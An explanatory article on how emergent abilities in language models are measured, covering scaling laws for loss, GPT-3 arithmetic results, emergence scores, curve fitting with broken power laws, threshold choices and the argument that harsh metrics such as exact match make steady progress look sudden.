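# Measuring emergent abilities of AI models across scales

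## What is an emergent ability, and what has to be measured to find one?

An emergent ability is one that larger AI models have but smaller models lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. The term became common in research on large language models around 2022, after several groups noticed that some skills, such as arithmetic, seemed to be absent until models reached a certain size. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed over whether these jumps are real features of the models or products of how people test them. The disagreement is largely about measurement, and following it requires some knowledge of what a language model is and how developers describe its size.

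### Language models and the scaling of loss

A language model is a program that predicts text. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, in which a token covers about 0.7 words on average. For each position in the text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities.

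The scale of a training run can mean the number of model parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the compute C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it carries the same information. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, and a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4.

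Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough data, loss followed a power law in N with an exponent of about 0.076. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Their formula had no floor, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. A common later form adds one:

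L = cN^(−α) + L0

Here L0 is the loss that remains however much size increases, α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks, and c scales that remainder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the same form for parameters, data or compute. Over large but finite ranges, the excess loss L − L0 is a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can fit the line to small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it.

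The power law holds for models built in the same way, but it does not carry over to progress through time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 successive OpenAI models on a fixed set of held-out code and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This change does not contradict the power law, because successive releases differ in more than scale, but it does show that a line fitted to one generation of models may reveal little about the next.

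### The definition and its two claims

Performance on particular tasks changes less predictably with scale than loss does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases from several model families and proposed the definition that most later work uses, that an emergent ability is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper added that extrapolating a scaling law from small models would not have predicted such an ability. It also described the typical curve, in which performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random.

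In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favour a stricter definition that also requires a compressed internal mechanism behind the ability. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued had not been tested against that standard, so the evidence on emergence still consists mainly of test scores.

The formal definition, read literally, covers too much. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. Professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, but nobody calls those emergent. Two further claims make the idea interesting. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) calls them sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the ability goes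 from absent to present over a narrow range of scale. Unpredictability means that nobody could have said beforehand at what scale this would happen.

Sharpness and unpredictability need different tests. To establish sharpness from a finished curve, a researcher needs scores from models on both sides of the rise, spaced closely enough to show how narrow it is, and a stated standard for what counts as narrow. To test unpredictability, a researcher has to set the larger models aside, fit a rule to the smaller ones, and commit to a prediction with a margin of error before looking at the larger models' scores. Either property can occur without the other. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A score that stays flat up to ten billion parameters and then climbs gently would still surprise someone who had seen only the smaller models' scores. This is why CSET treats advance prediction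 as an unresolved question even where a different metric smooths a jump away, since researchers devised the smoother metrics after seeing the jumps.

Most of the safety concern is about unpredictability. In CSET's example, models at a certain scale suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Developers who didn't expect this would have had no time to prepare safeguards, while developers who predicted it would have had time, even if the rise were equally steep. A test that finds no dangerous ability offers limited reassurance, because evaluations can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent.

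### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The standard illustration comes from Brown and colleagues, who tested eight models of the GPT-3 family on simple arithmetic. For each operation they drew 2,000 random problems, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. The prompt contained no solved examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or fifty (few-shot). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

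| Parameters | Two-digit addition, zero-shot | Two-digit addition, one-shot | Two-digit addition, few-shot | Three-digit addition, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.10 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 0.70 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.85 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.10 | 12.1 | 8.90 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.54 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 0.90 |
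| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 8.40 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 80.4 |

In the last column, six models spanning a fiftyfold range of size score below 1%, and the next two score 8.4% and 80.4%. Memorisation does not explain the rise. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling memorised answers.

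The scale at which an ability appears to emerge depends on the accuracy required and on the model family. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the scale at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3, although the model gets fewer than one addition in ten right at that size. If the threshold were half the answers right, the scale would be 175 billion. On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, Wei and colleagues put the jump at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Much smaller models now add almost without error. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) records 100% on simple addition for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 99% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 98.5% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion, all without any fine-tuning for arithmetic. Parameter count alone therefore does not explain why the smaller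 GPT-3 models added so poorly.

### Metrics and chance level

Brown and colleagues scored these sums by exact match, which gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. For questions with options, the usual metric is multiple-choice accuracy, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

Other metrics use more of the model's output. One is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Its negative logarithm is the model's total loss on that answer. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, Σ(p_k − y_k)², where p_k is the probability the model assigns to option k, and y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

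Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.26, a wrong one 0.28, and the remaining two 0.23 each. A slightly larger model swaps the two highest probabilities. Multiple-choice accuracy on the question goes from 0 to 1, while the probability of the correct answer moves only from 0.26 to 0.28 and the Brier score from 0.73 to 0.69. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such differences between metrics explain most published jumps.

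A score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, chance is 25%, so the 32.4% that the newsletter Understanding AI reports for GPT-2 represents very little knowledge, and GPT-3's 43.9% represents less than it seems to. For free-form answers, chance is usually slightly above zero. For example, of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, exactly 100 add up to 99, so a program that always printed "99" would score about 1% on two-digit addition. The four smallest GPT-3 models score below that level zero-shot and above it few-shot, but all eight scores look like zero on an ordinary graph.

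### From a training run to a point on the curve

Each point on a scaling curve results from a series of choices and chance events, any of which can introduce an error. One example is the 13-billion-parameter model's score on two-digit addition.

Measuring an emergent ability begins with a training run, whose random seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. A second run with a different seed might score differently, so a curve with one run per model size mixes the effect of size with the effect of the seed.

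The score also depends on the prompt. The same model scores 15.4% zero-shot, 73.0% one-shot and 55.5% few-shot, so it does better with one example than with fifty. The lower scores reflect a failure to elicit what the model can do. The prompt affects both the height of the jump and where it appears. The largest rise is between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters with one-shot prompts, and between 13 and 175 billion with zero-shot prompts. Better prompts may also be found long after training. CSET cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, as a technique that greatly improved mathematical performance in existing models.

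The model outputs a set of probabilities, which the tester has to turn into an answer. Always taking the most probable token hides a correct answer that is a close second. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities gives that answer a chance to appear but adds noise, since a single draw may miss a correct answer that the model would give one time in three.

The metric then reduces the answer to a number. It can give a near miss the same score as nonsense, and a strict metric can also penalise a correct answer for its form. Exact match, for example, gives no credit for "one hundred and twenty-four" when the answer key has "124".

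A score averaged over n independent questions has sampling error, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. For a model at chance on 1,500 three-option questions, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, the figure Brown and colleagues give for one of their language tests. For 2,000 sums and a success rate of 55.5%, it is 1.1 points, much smaller than the effect of the prompt. Scores near zero rest on very few correct answers, and the smallest model's 0.15% on three-digit addition amounts to only three. Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as the smallest difference in success probability it can detect. They put it at one divided by the number of questions, which is 0.05% for 2,000 questions. Some questions may also have leaked into the training data, and according to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of those in MMLU contain errors, which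 keeps legitimate scores below roughly 93%.

Last, the point needs a position on the horizontal axis, and even parameters can be counted in more than one way. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend is cleaner without them. By their formulas, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 85 million parameters without the token embedding and 124 million with it. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the embedding adds only about 5%. The choice shifts small models much further along the axis than large ones, which changes the slope of the curve.

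Ordering models by compute gives yet another ranking. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher but used similar compute, so the two are close together on a compute axis and far apart on a parameter axis. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share for safety standards, which would make loss the natural axis. But models with equal loss can still differ in ability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, scores on a broad index of benchmarks rise about half as fast at constant perplexity as at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%).

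Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no single quantity captures every aspect of scale. They observe that on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM scores above chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stay close to chance. Plotting the three models by parameter count alone would make those abilities seem to disappear as models grew.

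## How is a jump told from a steep slope when there are few model sizes?

Most model families come in four to eight sizes, so a published jump is often the difference in score between two neighbouring sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. An ability that improved steadily between those two sizes could produce the same four scores as one that appeared suddenly halfway. Several groups have tried to replace judgement by eye with a number, but the shortage of points limits each method in a different way.

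### The emergence score and linearity

The creators of BIG-Bench proposed two statistics for the shape of a scaling curve. Both start from the curve's total change, with a sign attached:

I(y) = sign(argmax y − argmin y) × (max y − min y)

Here y is the list of one family's scores, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. The second factor is the distance between the best and worst scores. The first is +1 if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score does, and −1 if it belongs to a smaller one, so an ability that declines with scale gets a negative value. The emergence score, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, call breakthroughness, divides this change by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. Linearity divides it by a different average of the same steps:

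Emergence score = I(y) / √median((y_i − y_(i−1))²)

Linearity = I(y) / √mean((y_i − y_(i−1))²)

Squaring each step removes its sign. The emergence score's denominator uses the median squared step, which does not depend on the size of the largest step, so a curve that is flat apart from one jump has a small denominator and a high emergence score. Linearity uses the mean instead, so the same jump increases the denominator and keeps linearity low. For a curve that never falls, linearity lies between √k, when all the change comes in one of k steps, and k, when the steps are equal. Four model sizes give three steps, so the range is only 1.7 to 3.

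| Scores, smallest model to largest | Median step | Emergence score | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 0.00, 0.13, 0.27, 0.40 | 0.13 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.01, 0.00, 0.03, 0.40 | 0.03 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.40 | 0.00 | undefined | 1.7 |

The first and third curves never differ by more than one percentage point. On a test of 100 questions, that is at most one answer per model, yet this small difference cuts the emergence score to a third. The last curve has the cleanest jump of the four, but its score is undefined because its median step is zero.

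Neither formula accounts for the spacing between model sizes. On two-digit addition with fifty examples in the prompt, the eight GPT-3 models have an emergence score of 33, but the same results limited to the four sizes available to Schaeffer and colleagues would give 13. On three-digit addition, the eight models score 321. The denominator there is the median change in success rate between adjacent sizes, which is 0.25 percentage points. With 2,000 questions and success rates near 0.5%, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 0.22 points, which means much of the denominator is noise in the test. A longer test would probably raise the emergence score even if the models stayed the same.

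### Turning the score into a significance test

The emergence score can rank curves, but it has no set threshold above which a smooth curve becomes an implausible explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used it to sort BIG-Bench results by metric, note that it "only suggests emergence", and they checked their results against a hand-annotated list. They also warn about the number of curves to search. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or some 88,000 combinations. If noise gave one curve in a thousand a high score, searching all of them would turn up about 88 such curves.

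Simulation can test how often chance alone would produce an emergence score as high as the observed one if the true curve were smooth. The researcher chooses a smooth curve as the null hypothesis and finds its success rate at each model size. The next step is to draw a random number of correct answers at each size, using that success rate and the real number of questions, and to compute an emergence score from the draws. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as high as the observed one.

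Suppose the odds of a correct answer rise 20-fold from each model size to the next, and the largest model succeeds 40% of the time. The true success rates are then 0.008%, 0.17%, 3.2% and 40%, and the emergence score without noise is 13. With 100 questions per model, the emergence score is 40 or more, or undefined, about 12% of the time, mostly because the third model gets only one answer right or none. An observed score of 40 would therefore be weak evidence against this smooth curve. With 2,000 questions per model, the third model's measured success rate would stay close to 3.2%, and an emergence score of 40 would almost never occur.

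A realistic simulation of noise has to include variation between training runs as well as between samples of questions. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in random seed. On a counting task, they could pick one seed whose scaling curve looked emergent and another whose curve looked linear. A simulation that omits variation between training runs will make jumps look more significant than they are.

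The choice of smooth curve matters even more. If the odds rose 66-fold with each step up in model size, the score without noise would already be about 41. A simulation can reject a slope of a given steepness, but some steeper slope will always fit the scores, and only models of intermediate size can narrow the range of possible slopes. With four sizes, "jump" can mean little more than "steeper than a slope we had reason to expect", and the researcher has to say where that expectation comes from.

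### Testing for departures from a straight line

In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) assumed that the expected slope is a straight line. Their procedure, EmergentEval, fits a line to a model family's scores against parameter count and measures how far the scores fall from it, using either mean absolute error or root mean square deviation. A deviation above 0.10 counts as emergent. They set that threshold beforehand by generating artificial smooth and emergent curves and choosing a value that roughly separated the two.

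O'Brien and colleagues applied the procedure to CodeGen1-Multi, a family of programming models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. The tasks were fixing bugs in Java code, translating Java into C#, and writing messages that describe changes to a program, with 100 cases each. The metrics were exact match and several measures of overlap with a reference answer. On the original test cases, no deviation exceeded 0.06. When they altered the bug-fixing cases, for example by replacing placeholder names with natural ones, two deviations passed the threshold, at 0.104 and 0.115. Both came from a fall in performance. With one prompt, the largest model began its answer with a comment line, and the testing software read only that line. They concluded that they had found no emergent abilities and that the prompt mattered more than the size of the model.

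The test could hardly have detected a jump. Suppose the scores at these four sizes were 0, 0, 0 and 0.40. The largest model is so much bigger than the others that it pulls the fitted line towards its own score, so the mean absolute error is only 0.048 and the root mean square deviation is 0.059. With the other scores still at zero, the largest model would have to score 0.68 before the root mean square deviation passed 0.10, and 0.83 before the mean absolute error did. If the regression used the logarithm of parameter count, the usual axis for scaling curves, the jump to 0.40 would give a mean absolute error of 0.12, and the verdict would reverse. The negative finding still looks right for these models because exact-match scores stayed at or near zero at every size. O'Brien and colleagues chose a straight line to avoid overfitting four points, and they recommend more sophisticated regressions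 where more sizes exist.

Change-point detection is the standard tool for finding a shift in a long series. One common method, CUSUM, adds up each observation's deviation from the overall mean, and the running total changes direction where the level shifts. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and a software package called ruptures to training checkpoints, which are far more numerous than model sizes, to find when a model begins to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It uses 1,000 sentence pairs per category. Four model sizes give such methods very little data. If only the largest model scores well, shuffling the four scores puts the high one last a quarter of the time, so a test based on shuffling cannot return a p-value below 0.25. In their simplest form, these methods also compare a shift with a constant level, so they can report a shift when there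 is only a steady slope.

### Fitting rival curves

A more flexible approach is to fit several curves to the same scores and see which one describes them best. The main candidates differ greatly in how many constants have to be fitted to the data. In the table, y is an error rate and x is scale.

| Curve | Formula | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = bx^(−c) | 2 |
| Power law with a floor | y = a + bx^(−c) | 3 |
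| Sigmoid in log x, start and end levels known | midpoint and steepness | 2 |
| Sigmoid in log x, levels unknown | the same plus two levels | 4 |
| Broken power law, one break | see below | 6 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | see below | 9 |

The broken power law comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who borrowed the idea from astrophysics. With one break it reads:

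y = a + bx^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

The constant a is the level that y approaches at unlimited scale, and b sets the height of the curve. The curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀ far below the break at scale d₁, where the large bracket is close to 1, and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁ far above the break, where the bracket behaves like (x/d₁)^(−c₁). The constant f₁ sets the width of the transition, with smaller values making it sharper. If the smallest models in a family perform at chance, c₀ is 0 and b is the chance-level error minus a, which leaves four constants to fit. Each further break adds three more constants.

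A broken power law has extra constants that let it describe curves simpler formulas cannot. An ordinary power law, with or without a floor, always flattens as scale grows. On ordinary axes it cannot stay level, drop and level off again, so when the data have that shape, the broken law is almost certain to fit better. A sigmoid is a fairer comparison because it is smooth and can take the same shape. Even if the broken law clearly fit best, that would not show what caused the bend. Caballero and colleagues treat a break as a change in the governing power law, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a single power law in per-token error, scored by a harsh metric, can produce the same bend.

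A curve with more constants usually fits better, whether or not the extra structure is real. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty of two points per constant to a measure of misfit. Its small-sample version, AICc, adds a further 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) for k constants and n data points. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest total. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) uses AICc to choose among four forms, with and without a floor or a break, and finds that a smoothly broken power law best describes how its models' loss falls with the amount of training data.

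In a family of eight model sizes, the correction adds 13.3 points to the score of a power law with a floor, which has k = 4 because the size of the noise counts as a constant. The one-break law has k = 7, which makes the correction divide by zero, so AICc cannot compare it with any other curve. The problem is worse with four sizes, because a four-constant sigmoid can typically pass through every point and leave no error from which to judge the fit.

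The choice of penalty can also change which curve is selected when the data cover only a short range. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026), a study of toy systems outside language modelling, fitted four growth curves to 213 short trajectories. A stretched exponential was the best fit for 49% of them by AIC and 41% by BIC, which penalises constants more heavily, while the power law's share rose from 16% to 22%. On the longest runs, of at least 200 training epochs, a power law with saturation was the best fit in all five comparisons. Fitting that curve to the short runs had not shown where growth would level off, because those runs ended before the curve began to flatten.

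Testing the curve on held-out model sizes is a more direct check, because a curve that only fits the noise will predict new points badly. Caballero and colleagues recommend setting aside the largest few points in the fitting data to choose the number of breaks, then testing the chosen curve on still larger ones. On 20 language tasks, their formula extrapolated most accurately in 75% of cases, compared with 10% for the next best. But most of these fits used data from around a break, so the result does not show that the formula can predict a break from data well below it.

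The GPT-3 family shows the limits of holding out model sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted a curve to the seven smaller models and used it to predict the performance of the 175-billion-parameter one. They present tasks on which this worked, but report that on many others, variation between seeds was so high that an accurate prediction would have needed considerably more than seven points. A curve with a single break has six constants, only one fewer than the number of points. Setting aside two of the seven points to choose the number of breaks would leave five, fewer than the number of constants.

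Even loss, which changes smoothly with scale, is hard to predict from a few models. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to their losses. One anomalous model could distort a fit, and the best error they typically obtained was about 4%, close to the 3.5% by which loss can vary between random seeds. They found that several small models sometimes predict better than one large one, because averaging reduces the noise. Reusing constants from another family leaves fewer to estimate, which helped in some cases, but the resulting fits could fail badly. For Meta's OPT family, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model from models of up to 30 billion parameters were still 15% off. Test scores near a jump are likely to be harder to predict than loss.

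A fitted break therefore needs an interval as well as a best estimate. Most methods for estimating scaling laws return only a single best curve, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025). *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses the one-break formula as a baseline, notes that the fit comes with no estimate of its uncertainty. One way to get an interval is to fix the break at a trial scale, refit the other constants, and repeat this across the axis. The interval contains every trial scale at which the fit is not appreciably worse than the best. If a family scores near zero at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, with no models in between, a sharp break almost anywhere between those sizes will fit about equally well. A published figure such as "emerges at 60 billion" would then only reflect the software's starting guess.

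### Why data from below a break cannot locate it

Forecasting is harder than describing a finished curve, because scores from models below a sharp break give almost no information about it. Suppose a model family starts with an error rate of 100% (c₀ = 0, a = 0 and b = 1) and the exponent after the break is 1. If the transition is wide, with f₁ = 1, a model at half the break's scale already answers a third of the questions correctly, and the coming improvement is easy to see. If the transition is sharp, with f₁ = 0.1, the same model has an accuracy of about 0.01%, and a model at a tenth of the break's scale answers about one question in 100 billion correctly. Scores from small models would look the same whether the break lay at 10 billion parameters, lay at 100 billion, or did not exist.

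Caballero and colleagues measured this limit by training a very small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) on four-digit addition. They varied the number of training examples between 144 and 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 seeds at each point. The curve broke sharply at about 415 examples. Their formula extrapolated it accurately only when the fitting data included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. They then generated noiseless data from the fitted curve, to simulate averaging over infinitely many training runs, and still needed points up to 415 examples. Averaging more seeds can therefore reduce how far the data must extend to about the location of a sharp break, but apparently not much below it. Data that ended well before a second sharp break would not reveal that one either.

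This limit applies to forecasting from the score itself. A different measurement of the same small models might change earlier, which could make it possible to predict the scale at which the break occurs.

### When an ability counts as present

Researchers often avoid curve fitting and simply record the scale at which a score first passes a threshold. The threshold then affects which ability seems to come first. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, derives the reason from a power law with a floor, L = L∞ + Cx^(−α). Solving for the scale at which the error falls to a threshold ε gives:

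x = (C / (ε − L∞))^(1/α)

The model size at which accuracy crosses a threshold depends on the threshold and on the error curve's coefficient, exponent and floor. Suppose two abilities improve smoothly, with no jump and no error floor. One has an error of x^(−0.5) and the other an error of 3/x, where x is the model size in billions of parameters. At a threshold of 50% accuracy, the first ability appears at 4 billion parameters and the second at 6 billion. At 80% accuracy, the order reverses, with the second appearing at 15 billion and the first at 25 billion.

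Wang tested how much such choices matter using data from *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which followed 91 simple tasks through training. The data cover training checkpoints rather than model sizes, but the problem of choosing a threshold is the same. Liu and colleagues found that models acquire skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The order was consistent when an ability counted as present at a fixed accuracy, but not when the threshold was a set fraction of each model's own best score.

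Liu and colleagues also proposed that combined tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it, emerge after their components. Wang used the four training runs with public trajectories to check whether two tasks emerge in the same order across models more often when one is a component of the other than when they are unrelated simple tasks. The table gives the difference in agreement on order for two ways of selecting tasks from the same release.

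| How emergence was timed | Difference, 29 tasks | Difference, 27 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First reaches 30% accuracy | +0.250 | +0.207 |
| First reaches 40% | +0.235 | −0.029 |
| First reaches 50% | +0.079 | +0.043 |
| First reaches 60% | +0.042 | −0.059 |
| First reaches 70% | +0.075 | +0.018 |
| Steepest rise | +0.278 | +0.192 |
| Area under the curve | +0.128 | +0.142 |

At a threshold of 30%, the component tasks appear to impose a strong common order. At 60%, the effect is small in one selection and negative in the other. The threshold results are based on only 11 to 17 pairs of linked tasks in the larger selection and 5 to 7 in the smaller, and every resampling range in the larger selection includes zero. The data are too limited to show which threshold gives the right answer, but a study reporting only one of them could have reached either conclusion, depending on which it chose.

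Measures without a threshold do not remove the problem. Across the 29 tasks, excluding ties, the component came before the combined task in 62% of comparisons by area under the curve, but in only 25% by steepest rise. Some of the reversals, where the combined task came first, result from how the tasks were scored. One checkpoint of an OLMo 2 model had 81% accuracy when giving a word's first letter in capitals, but 7% when giving the first letter alone. Wang attributes such cases to stricter answer formats in the simpler tasks.

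## How does the choice of metric make steady progress look sudden?

The shape of a scaling curve depends on the metric as well as the models. On some metrics, scores barely change when a weak model improves but rise sharply when a better model improves by the same amount. When Wei and colleagues catalogued emergent abilities in 2022, they noted that requiring an exact match on a long answer could make many small gains look like a jump, but judged this "at best an incomplete explanation". A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues developed the idea into a formula and tested it. They concluded that some published emergent abilities are a mirage, caused mainly by the metric and secondarily by test sets too small to measure weak performance. They did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

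### From loss to exact match

The derivation starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that the average loss per token on a task's answers, ℓ, falls as a power of model size N:

ℓ(N) = (c/N)^α

Here α is the exponent, as before, and c is now the size at which the loss equals 1. Because loss is −log p, the probability of the correct token is:

p(N) = exp(−ℓ(N)) = exp(−(c/N)^α)

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long, and the metric is exact match. If every token has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is:

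Exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^α)

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, and its expected value is:

Token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Halving the error rate halves the edit distance whatever the starting error rate, but the effect on exact match depends heavily on where the model starts. The table shows this for a ten-token answer, with α = 0.5 and a smallest model that gets half its tokens right.

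| Parameters | Loss per token | Per-token success | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 3.8 billion | 0.36 | 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 18 billion | 0.16 | 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 183 billion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls most between the two smallest models, from five to three, but exact match rises by less than three percentage points. Exact match rises by 40 points between the two largest models, even though the number of wrong tokens falls least there. On a test of 100 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model would most likely score zero.

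A longer answer shifts the exact-match curve toward larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic size axis. In the formula, making the answer ten times as long has the same effect as dividing the model's size by 10^(1/α), which is 100 in this example. The curve is steepest where the score is about 37%, and its slope there depends only on α. With α = 0.5, the score climbs at a rate of about 42 points per tenfold increase in size. With 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for pretraining loss, the rate would be about 6 points. A harsh metric therefore can't produce a steep jump unless the loss on the task itself falls much faster than pretraining loss does.

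### Where the assumptions fail

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the independence assumption is "not true" and that a constant error rate is "empirically false". They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. For a single question, multiplying the token probabilities is exact if the model samples its answer at random and each probability is conditional on the correct tokens before it. The approximation comes from using one average probability for every token of every question.

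Questions usually differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a per-token success rate of 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. The average is 0.70 and the expected number of wrong tokens is 3, as in the second row of the table, but exact match is 30% instead of 2.8%. Tokens within an answer also differ in difficulty. If nine tokens have a success rate of 0.99 and the tenth, perhaps a digit that depends on a carry, has a rate of 0.10, the average is 0.90. The formula gives an exact match of 35%, while the true figure is 9%.

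GPT-3's addition scores offer a check on the power law. The formula implies that the total loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the exact-match score. For three-digit addition with fifty examples in the prompt, the implied loss is 6.5 at 125 million parameters and 4.7 at 6.7 billion, a fall of about 17% for each tenfold increase in size. It then drops to 0.22 at 175 billion, a fall of nearly 90% per tenfold increase. A single power law would give the same percentage throughout, so the curve still bends after the scores are converted to loss.

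The bend has at least two possible causes. Easy sums and lucky guesses can raise a weak model's average score, which would make its implied loss too low. Or the loss on addition may actually fall slowly at first and then quickly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the probabilities for individual questions, and only averages were published.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, a family that included versions trained to follow instructions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. This held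 whether the models always output the most probable token or sampled tokens at random.

The formula also predicts that exact-match accuracy should fall geometrically as answers get longer, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length. The results approximately matched both patterns. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks under exact match.

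Because the outputs stayed fixed, any difference between the two curves must come from the scoring. This comparison isolates the effect of scoring much better than one between different tasks. It still can't rule out a sudden change at some scale between the two largest models, which are far apart in size.

It is also somewhat unclear what edit distance measures. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) explains the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But if each digit is a token, 376 and 978 have the same edit distance from the correct answer, 378. A model can also lower its edit distance without learning to add, by learning how many digits a sum usually has or by estimating the first digit. Steady progress in edit distance may therefore include progress on skills other than addition.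 The small models' above-chance scores are better evidence on addition itself because they use exact match.

### Which metrics produce jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a broader test on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a real change in ability, it should appear under every reasonable metric for the task. They calculated emergence scores for results under the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics and found possible emergence under at most five. In a separate set of hand-annotated cases, emergence appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

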